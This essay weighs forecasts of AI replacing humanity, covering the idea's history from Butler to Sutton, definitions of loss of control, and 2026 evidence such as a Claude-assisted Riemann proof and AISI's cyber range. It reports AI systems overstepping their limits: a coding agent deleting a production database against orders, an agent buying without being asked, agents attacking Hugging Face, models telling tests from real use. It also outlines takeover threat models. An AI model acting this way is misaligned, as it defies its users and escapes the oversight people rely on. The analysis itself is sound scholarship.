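# Machine Succession as a Forecast: Judging Claims That AI Will Replace Humanity

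## What a forecast of machine succession claims

Machine succession is a lasting state in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems have replaced humans in deciding the course of events. Humans might die out or live on, perhaps comfortably. Writers and scientists have predicted machine succession since the 1860s, and in 2026 some people who build AI also predict it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who mentioned humanity's permanent loss of power casually, as a settled fact.

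Such predictions rely on a few terms. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems on very large amounts of text and other data, and the trained systems can write software, work through mathematics and hold a conversation. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a computer. For example, an agent told to repair a program reads the files, changes some of them, runs the program and tries again if it still fails. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among the companies that now aim for it. Alignment is the problem of getting highly capable systems to act reliably in accordance with human intentions and interests, a definition that *Reframing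 AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### The idea since 1863

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, under the name Cellarius. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants and animals, and concluded that people were building their own successors. He expected people to survive and become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would probably be better off, he thought, because the machines would still need people to feed, repair and build them. He nevertheless ended the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately. Two years later he wrote to the same paper again and described machines as extensions of the human body. Writers on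 succession still disagree about whether machines are a rival species or an extension of humans.

The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in about 1951, in a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He argued that machines that had begun to think would soon surpass human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

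I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied the mechanism that many later forecasts use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

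That date was for the machine's arrival, and Good gave none for a loss of human control. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some collections of his sayings omit that condition, making the claim unconditional. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had left open whether the outcome would be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

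In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) fitted the same mechanism into a history of life and foresaw a humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He said the change would be complete when machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. AI that writes better AI but needs people to make its chips and run its power stations falls short of this demanding threshold. The publisher's description of the book predicts human equivalence in machines within forty years, or by 2028, but Moravec wrote only that the takeover itself would come "sooner or later".

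Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), has given the argument a compact recent form. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) he set out four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
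3. They will not stop at human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but the conclusion depends mostly on the fourth, that intelligent beings tend to gain power. Succession requires the much stronger claim that they gain so much power that humans permanently stop deciding the course of events, and Sutton offers no separate argument for it. The words "or augmented humans" also broaden the forecast. If people with AI-enhanced minds came to run the world, Sutton's forecast would come true, but a forecast of machine succession might not.

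The dates in these texts are for machine capabilities, and none of the passages gives a date for succession itself. Succession comes "at some stage" in Turing, "sooner or later" in Moravec and "over time" in Sutton, and Butler calls it "simply a question of time". Good's date for the machine passed at the end of the twentieth century, but an undated forecast of succession cannot expire in this way.

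### Forecast, scenario, warning and wish

Butler's letter combines a prediction, praise and a call to arms within a few pages. Later writing on succession often mixes them too, though each needs a different kind of support. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, and events show whether it was right. A scenario is a detailed story of how events could go, and its author need not think it likely. A warning is a claim about what will happen unless people act, so it can be sound even if the event never happens. A wish is a preference for some outcomes over others, and no event can confirm it.

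*'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026) is a clear example of a scenario. The biophysicist Gregory Stock works out how AI might rid itself of humanity, but he does not believe in such doomsday outcomes, so he is not forecasting extinction. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres similarly labels a story about the transition from human to AI rule as a hypothesis about what might happen, not a prescription.

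Forecasts and wishes are harder to separate, because many writers put both into one sentence. Sutton (2026), in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, writes that one can see AI as an "inevitable" stage in the history of the universe, and that people should then welcome it with courage and pride. The second claim does not follow from the first, because people do not welcome every event they cannot prevent. A change worth welcoming may also never happen. Parekh (2026), in an essay on "handoverism", defines this new word as the idea that humanity "will, or should" give control of its future to AI. A person can believe either part without the other. The employee whom Teslo met believed only that it will happen. He expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone and added that this was "not my preferred outcome".

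Successionism is the view that machine succession would be good, or that people should bring it about. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the word. Sigal Samuel of Vox, whose definition Torres quotes, applies it to people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humanity went extinct. Torres answers that these people are only one camp, and that others in Silicon Valley dislike the idea of AI displacing us. This second group wants posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves, with minds merged with machines or uploaded to them.

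One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". An article in The Nation, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), sets beside this a post of 2017 in which Altman saw two options for humanity. It could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or it could merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do.)

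The objection is useful to anyone judging a forecast, because a world run by uploaded humans and a world run by AI are different events. Some people want posthumans and ordinary humans to coexist, which Torres calls totally implausible because posthumans would find the old species useless and in the way. That is itself a forecast, yet Torres relies on it when classifying people by what they want. Torres includes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, among the examples of "pro-extinctionists", while granting that Amodei would probably never publicly say the species should die out. Someone who hopes for coexistence and misjudges its chances has made a bad forecast, but it takes other evidence to show that the person wishes for extinction.

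Remarks on social media can be too vague to classify. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post praises an outcome, but it gives no date or probability and doesn't specify whether humans would still exist.

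Wishes can also shape forecasts. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that thinking about AI's dangers is painful, and that ideologies will spread if they ease this pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. If so, some people believe in inevitability partly because it comforts them. That is a reason to ask for their evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong. The same applies to people who find it comforting to believe that nothing will change.

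### A scale of outcomes

The verb "replace" adds a confusion of its own. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, and their "replacement doctrine" is the mildest. In it AI does some or most of the tasks that humans do now, while civilisation goes on and people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Torres uses "replacement view" for the position that posthumans should take the place of our species altogether. Between these two uses lies a range of outcomes:

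1. AI systems do most of the tasks that people do now.
2. AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, which is known as research automation.
3. Humans lose control of some AI systems.
4. Humans lose control for good, over the course of events as a whole.
5. Humans die out.

Each of these can happen without the next. AI could do most office and factory work while progress in AI itself still depended on the judgement of a few thousand researchers. AI research could also be automated while nurses and plumbers carried on as before. Nor does automating research have to mean that humans lose control. The "dominance doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe depends on that possibility. Its supporters expect AI to speed up AI research enormously, and they expect the first country or company to get there to keep control of the result and gain overwhelming power over its rivals. A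 very small group of humans would still rule in that world.

People could also lose control of some systems and later regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, people take the systems offline despite resistance, and services gradually recover.

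Machine succession falls under the fourth outcome. AI systems might seize control (takeover), humans might lose influence step by step (gradual disempowerment), or people might deliberately give their authority away (handover). None of these has to end in extinction. In Butler's version, for example, humans live on contentedly as the machines' domestic animals.

Human extinction does not guarantee machine succession. If an engineered plague killed everyone while machines still needed human maintenance, the machines would stop too. Butler made this point in 1863, when he wrote that without mankind the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Great Britain would be if all their animals died and all foreign trade stopped. The fifth outcome is therefore not a stronger version of the fourth, and a probability for one cannot be used as a probability for the other.

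### What it means to lose control

Definitions of "loss of control" vary widely in official documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the International AI Safety Report, a survey by experts from many countries, the term applies only when AI operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues, of the research organisation Apollo Research, test both definitions on real cases. In one, a coding system deleted a company's production database despite explicit orders to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both cases were losses of control on a literal reading of the European wording, but they fell far short of the International AI Safety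 Report's definition.

Stix and colleagues classify loss-of-control events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds. Together these give three grades. A "Deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain, as with the database. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great effort. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

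The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the damage in dollars. Eight of the 12 fell into the bounded grade and four into the strict one. The conversion from dollars to the scale of 0 to 100 is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Human extinction, counted as $550 trillion in damage, scores 100. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This figure is a threshold for national-level events, adapted from a US government risk assessment. Each additional point on the scale means about 40% more damage.

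The grades are more useful than the graph for a forecast of succession. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show an outcome that is permanent but has a low dollar cost, such as a world of well-fed humans who no longer decide anything. The team also left human disempowerment out of the study because of its uncertain nature, so their count of scenarios is weak evidence of how seriously the literature takes succession without extinction.

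Chin and colleagues come closer to that case by asking what control is in the first place. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it comes whatever anyone does. Nobody controls a fair lottery either, since no one can win it reliably. Being in control takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
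- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety;
- parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

Humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, even when the AI involved is far below superintelligence. Chin and colleagues point to courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. The judges and editors achieve less of what they set out to do, but no machine is in charge instead. A forecast of machine succession therefore makes two separate claims, that humans stop deciding and that AI systems decide in their place. Evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second.

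The second consequence is that control always belongs to someone and applies to some level of goals. A person ruled by a kind AI might reach every daily goal, from food to friendship, even though humanity had lost the power to choose or change its larger goals. In these terms, successionism is the wish that humanity give up setting those larger goals. Sutton raised the difficulty, in his conversation with Patel, that most people have never had any influence over atom bombs or nation states, so it is unclear what they would lose. Under the definition, most individuals would lose little at that level. The governments, companies and electorates that now have some influence would lose it, and a forecast has to name them.

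### One claim, rewritten

A forecast like "AI will replace humanity by 2035" cannot settle an argument, because each part of it has several possible meanings.

| Words | Possible meanings |
|---|---|
| "AI" | one superintelligent system; millions of agents with different owners; people merged with machines, as Sutton allows |
| "replace" | do people's work (Amadori and colleagues); keep people as people keep horses (Butler); outlive the species (Torres) |
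| "humanity" | workers; governments; every living person |
| "by 2035" | the change has begun; nobody can reverse it any more; it is complete |
| "will" | more likely than not; almost certain; certain |

A version aimed at machine succession could run as follows:

> On 31 December 2035, AI systems will have the final say over the national budgets, the armed forces and the largest AI computing centres of countries that together produce more than half of world output, and no human institution will be able to take that authority back.

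The subject is now AI systems in named roles, set against human institutions. The threshold is final authority in three fields, over half the world economy. The test needs a panel of judges whom supporters and doubters of the claim choose together in advance, and who rule a year after the date. They answer "yes" only if both of these hold:

- Throughout December 2035, the AI systems' decisions in all three fields took effect in those countries without any person or institution having the power to refuse them.
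- Courts, parliaments, governments or armies tried to overrule the systems or switch them off, and had still not succeeded by the end of 2036. Where nobody tried, the judges answer "yes" only if the law gives the systems final authority and leaves humans no procedure for withdrawing it.

In every other case the answer is "no".

These choices are open to dispute, and writing them down makes the disputes easier to see. Half of world output is an arbitrary threshold. A minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends, but could refuse, counts here as a human in control. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment will object that a minister who never refuses has no real control. That person can write a rival claim with a different threshold, for instance that ministers reject fewer than one in a thousand recommendations. Both sides can then see that they disagree about the meaning of control,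 and perhaps about nothing else. "Lasting" is also hard to judge, because no judge in 2036 can observe the year 2100, and a failed attempt to regain control is only a substitute for permanence. Under any wording, a "yes" is harder to announce than a "no", because AI systems might have killed or captured the judges. Forecasters should therefore state the chance that a well-informed outsider would rule "yes", whether or not anyone could announce that ruling.

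With the same date but a different reading of "replace", the sentence becomes another claim: on 31 December 2035, fewer than half of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have paid work. Official employment statistics could settle this within weeks. The claim could come true while humans remained firmly in control of government, or prove false because people still went to work even though AI systems commanded the armies. Someone who cites layoffs as proof that AI is replacing humanity has evidence on the employment claim, but the short sentence is ambiguous enough that people can mistake it for evidence on the other claim.

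The rewritten claim still needs a probability in place of "will", because giving the same event a 5% chance or a 90% chance makes for very different forecasts. Sutton's "inevitable" amounts to 100%, but he gives no date, so no number of years without succession can count against his forecast.

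## What frontier AI systems have been shown to do

Within five days in November 2026, a mathematician released a proof and the news site Axios reported on unreleased AI models. A forecaster of machine succession could cite both as signs of what AI can now do, but the proof deserves much more trust because anyone can check it by computer, while hardly anyone outside two companies can examine the models.

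### Six kinds of evidence

It helps to sort statements about AI by what stands behind them. From the most direct support to the least, they fall into six kinds:

1. Results in real use. An AI system has done something outside any test, and other people can inspect the result.
2. Independent tests. An organisation that did not build the system set the tasks and judged the outcome.
3. A developer's own tests. The company that built the system chose the tasks, the measure and what to publish.
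4. Reports about unreleased systems. Insiders or journalists describe a system that outsiders cannot try.
5. Inference to a wider ability. Someone sees one skill and concludes that the system has a broader one.
6. Projection. Someone expects future systems to have an ability because of a trend, a plan or a theory.

This order ranks evidence by how direct it is, but a careful test by a developer can be worth more than a careless independent one. A reader also needs to know which system did the work, how much people helped it, and under what conditions.

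One remark can combine a demonstrated result, an inference and a projection. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in the late summer of 2026 that many aspects of science combine engineering and mathematics. He therefore expected that within twelve months models "could be once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). AI's results in mathematics and engineering can be inspected. The step from them to science as a whole is an inference, and it leaves out the experiments that someone has to choose and carry out. The twelve months are a projection, and a reader can accept the mathematical results without accepting either the projection or the inference.

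The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) is a good model of how to distinguish between kinds of evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. They acknowledge that their evidence is uneven. They have robust observations for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for risks from future capabilities. They write that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing "in experimental settings", and state separately that real-world manipulation with AI has occurred but is not yet widespread. They consider three courses plausible for the years to 2030 (a slowdown, the present pace and a dramatic acceleration) and do not choose between them.

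Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. One reason is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

The team used evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Their judgement that "current systems lack the capabilities" to escape human control permanently therefore applies to the systems of late 2025. Anyone quoting it a year later would need to check it against newer results.

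### The Riemann proof and its human guide

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. The positions of these points determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he found with an internal version of the company's model, Claude.

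Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A Lean proof can run without error and still fail to establish the intended theorem if its author stated the theorem wrongly or assumed something unproved. A mathematician named Sutherland checked both points. The theorem matched the official wording in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checking programs also accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release.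 Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody has to trust Anthropic to accept the proof, which makes it the most direct kind of evidence, but the account of how it was produced depends mostly on Alpöge's own four-page note. According to the note, serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November, with Alpöge choosing the direction and Claude proposing and developing arguments. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) highlights one idea that Alpöge credits to Claude, the right length for a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge also acknowledges that he has a limited command of some of the mathematics and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard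 noted that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026).

Claude and Alpöge both contributed, so this doesn't show that Claude can settle such problems unaided. An earlier attempt gives some idea of what each contributed. In August 2026 Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result: mathematicians had shown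 that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

Claude produced new mathematics that specialists respected when a layman encouraged it, but the proof came under the direction of a specialist, Alpöge. His guidance could explain the difference, but so could a better model or the longer time, since he and Claude had six weeks and the layman's attempt in August had only a few days. Nobody has published a run that separates these causes. After an earlier result by Alpöge and Claude, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggested to Fortune (2026) that the remaining human part might be knowing what to ask.

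Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. The Lean proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones without human help. A finance minister gets no such clear verdict on a budget and may wait years for ambiguous results. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of an ability to govern.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines. The most detailed public figures on research automation come from OpenAI, which measured how often its agents complete tasks its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

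The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table adds three broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

| Work handed to agents | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
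| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Since the rates differ so much, the average depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If half of all delegated tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, agents would succeed in 52% of them at the rates in the table. If researchers then delegated enough monitoring to make it three quarters of the tasks, the average would rise to about 66%, even though no agent had improved. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

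The way success was judged adds uncertainty. OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Tasks could count as successful even if people had helped, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November percentages are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so they are more useful for judging independence.

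An average of 46% is also too low for work that nobody checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimated how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. After adjusting OpenAI's figures in the agents' favour, he arrived at tasks that take a human about 16 minutes. The figure for Google was about nine minutes. Agents can still be very useful at that level. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

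OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher said that Codex, the company's programming assistant, had identified key insights while they worked together. Another had supplied the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

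In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Chin and colleagues' definition of control treats this ability to choose and change goals as central, and OpenAI's figures show no sign that staff have given it up. The figures do suggest that the rest of the work could shift to agents quickly. In May the agents ran for about half a working day per researcher per day, and by October they ran for 5.7 working days.

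### A network built to resist attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier systems, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no deliberately planted weaknesses. The task was to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

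AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the range's network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

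Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that the model has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate there were 75%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so AISI has a sample of one for estimating how often the model would succeed against companies in general.

The test conditions limit the result further. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. An error in the setup gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that automatic protection was running but no human or AI defenders were watching, and that one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most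 organisations rely on.

Real networks would in some ways be easier to attack than this test, since they contain old, forgotten equipment and Zero Energy had none. AISI regards its results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

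The result shows that AI systems can carry out a long intrusion without human help, which removes one reason to doubt a forecast of machine succession. The test did not cover whether they could keep what they had gained once people noticed.

### From benchmarks to ordinary work

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, usually ones that a program can mark. Ordinary work has loose instructions, and a person has to judge whether the result is good enough. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measured the difference on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's changes to real software projects passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR (2025) examined 15 of the changes by hand, none was usable without further work.

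Models have improved greatly since then, but people still have to check their work. TechRadar reports that tasks that agents at OpenAI appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. The agents struggle with research judgement, planning experiments and producing reliable results. Infobae reports that some of the company's researchers described part of the output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Even work that is mostly right can be unusable to an employer until an expert finds and fixes the errors.

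Naam compared benchmarks with the records of daily work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as the OpenAI records do, and 41 times as long as the Google records do. Part of the gap arises because METR times its benchmark tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Benchmarks also favour clear-cut tasks, because a program must be able to mark them.

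The multiples are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark side of the comparison from scores on a general index of AI ability and adjusted OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats a benchmark result as a description of daily work.

### Models that outsiders cannot examine

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

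This evidence is weakly documented, and its claims are best judged separately. Other evidence gives good support to the claim that stronger internal models exist, since unreleased versions of Claude produced both the August result on the zeta function and the Riemann proof. A separate incident supports the claim that such models can be hard to control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and OpenAI responded by pausing some training, as Fortune (2026) reported. The claim that the models are "far more powerful" has much less support, because an employee's impression doesn't specify a task, a success rate or conditions that an outsider could reproduce.

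The employees deserve to be taken seriously because they have seen things that outsiders have not. But they may also be influenced by fear for safety, pride in their work or an interest in the company's share price, any of which can make a model seem more formidable than it is. Anthropic had gone public that same month. Companies also make the claims harder to judge by choosing what outsiders may see. According to Naam, Anthropic had METR remove the most informative evidence from a review of the company's progress.

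A forecaster can reasonably conclude that public tests lag behind the strongest systems, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure. This is a reason to be less certain in both directions, but it is not evidence that unreleased models have any particular ability, such as running a power station or deceiving a government.

### Failures that did not last

When Anthropic announced the August result, Scientific American wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof. The proof came about three months later. Both assessments were reasonable descriptions of the August result, and Anthropic may well have been right about the techniques. Readers would have been wrong only if they took these assessments as evidence of a limit on what AI could do.

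AISI made a forecast of that kind, and it proved wrong within the year. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and the institute built harder simulations that it expected to last. Its experts misjudged the pace of progress even though they had designed the test and knew the models.

A failure shows that one system, with certain tools and a certain budget, did not do a task on a certain date. It becomes evidence of a deeper limit when different systems fail at the task over several years, more time and computing power make no difference, and someone can explain the failures. Failure to guess a properly random password meets all of these conditions, but a poor research plan written by a model in November 2026 does not.

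Concluding that every barrier must fall because these two did would be just as careless. Famous problems attract effort, and their solutions make headlines, but people rarely report an agent's repeated coding failures. Some tasks also depend on things that do not improve with the model, such as the months it takes to build a power line.

### El Louadi's argument a year later

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), dated 30 November 2025, gives the sceptical case in its strongest factual form. Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis responds to two publications from that year which warn that superintelligence could soon destroy humanity or make it obsolete. El Louadi argues that both depend on a chain, going back to Good, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, and superintelligence with the wrong goals turns lethal. According to El Louadi, nobody has observed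 any link in that chain in sixty years.

Much of this matched the evidence at the time. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (2025) reported that by December 2025 AISI had found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no tested model had behaved harmfully of its own accord. A year later, parts of the argument need revision.

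| El Louadi's claim in 2025 | The record in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI system has improved itself continuously and by itself | Still true of the public record. At OpenAI, people set research priorities and decide what to scale up |
| Every major advance in AI came from human researchers | Overtaken in part. An OpenAI researcher credits Codex with key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. No public account describes a model that conceived and introduced a new design by itself |
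| Current models are narrow | Overtaken. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose language model, broke into AISI's hardened network. OpenAI's agents monitor training runs, analyse results and write code |
| No model has shown autonomous strategic awareness | Weakened. Models increasingly recognise tests, and agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has shown a model pursuing a long-term strategy of its own in the world |
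| Nobody has observed misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct | Still true. OpenAI nevertheless concedes that it does not know how to automate AI research fully and safely |

El Louadi's argument that progress has no sudden bend was weak even in 2025. El Louadi supports it by plotting a smooth line of falling error from 2012 to 2025, but used a published formula to calculate expected error from the growth in computing power instead of measuring how good the models were. Under that formula, steady growth in computing power always gives a steady line, so the line would have looked the same if AI systems had begun to improve themselves in 2025.

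El Louadi also argues that research is yielding diminishing returns. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that maximum, however fast the models are improving at other things.

The most important step in the argument is from "not observed" to "unlikely". El Louadi writes that sixty years without these phenomena should shift opinion towards scepticism. How far it should shift depends on when believers expected to see them. Suppose someone gave machine succession by 2050 a 20% chance, and thought the chance of seeing no self-improving AI by 2025 was 90% if succession was coming and 100% if it was not. If none had appeared by the end of 2025, their 20% would fall to about 18%. The shift would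 be much larger for someone who had confidently expected self-improving AI by 2020. Lethal misalignment is a special case, because people who observed it on a global scale would not have survived to report it.

El Louadi divides risks into observable ones, such as job losses and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as self-improving AI. In 2026 a good deal of evidence appeared that falls between these categories. METR (2026) wrote in July that there were many credible claims of AI speeding up the improvement of AI, but that it was hard to tell by how much. That falls well short of the intelligence explosion Good imagined, but some steps towards it have now been observed.

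### What nobody has shown

No published result up to early December 2026 comes close to showing that AI systems can keep their chips, power and machines running, and replace them, without human labour. Moravec set this self-sufficiency as the threshold for a complete takeover. Every result described here depends on people who mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and replace broken parts.

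Those results concern mathematics, software and computer networks, and none involved physical work. Physical upkeep also demands great reliability. Suppose that replacing a failed part in a data centre takes 20 separate steps, and that a robot performs each with 95% success but cannot recover from a mistake. It would finish the job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real robots can sometimes recover, which would raise the figure. But the robots also need repairs and spare parts, and the chain of factories required to provide them has never run without people, even briefly.

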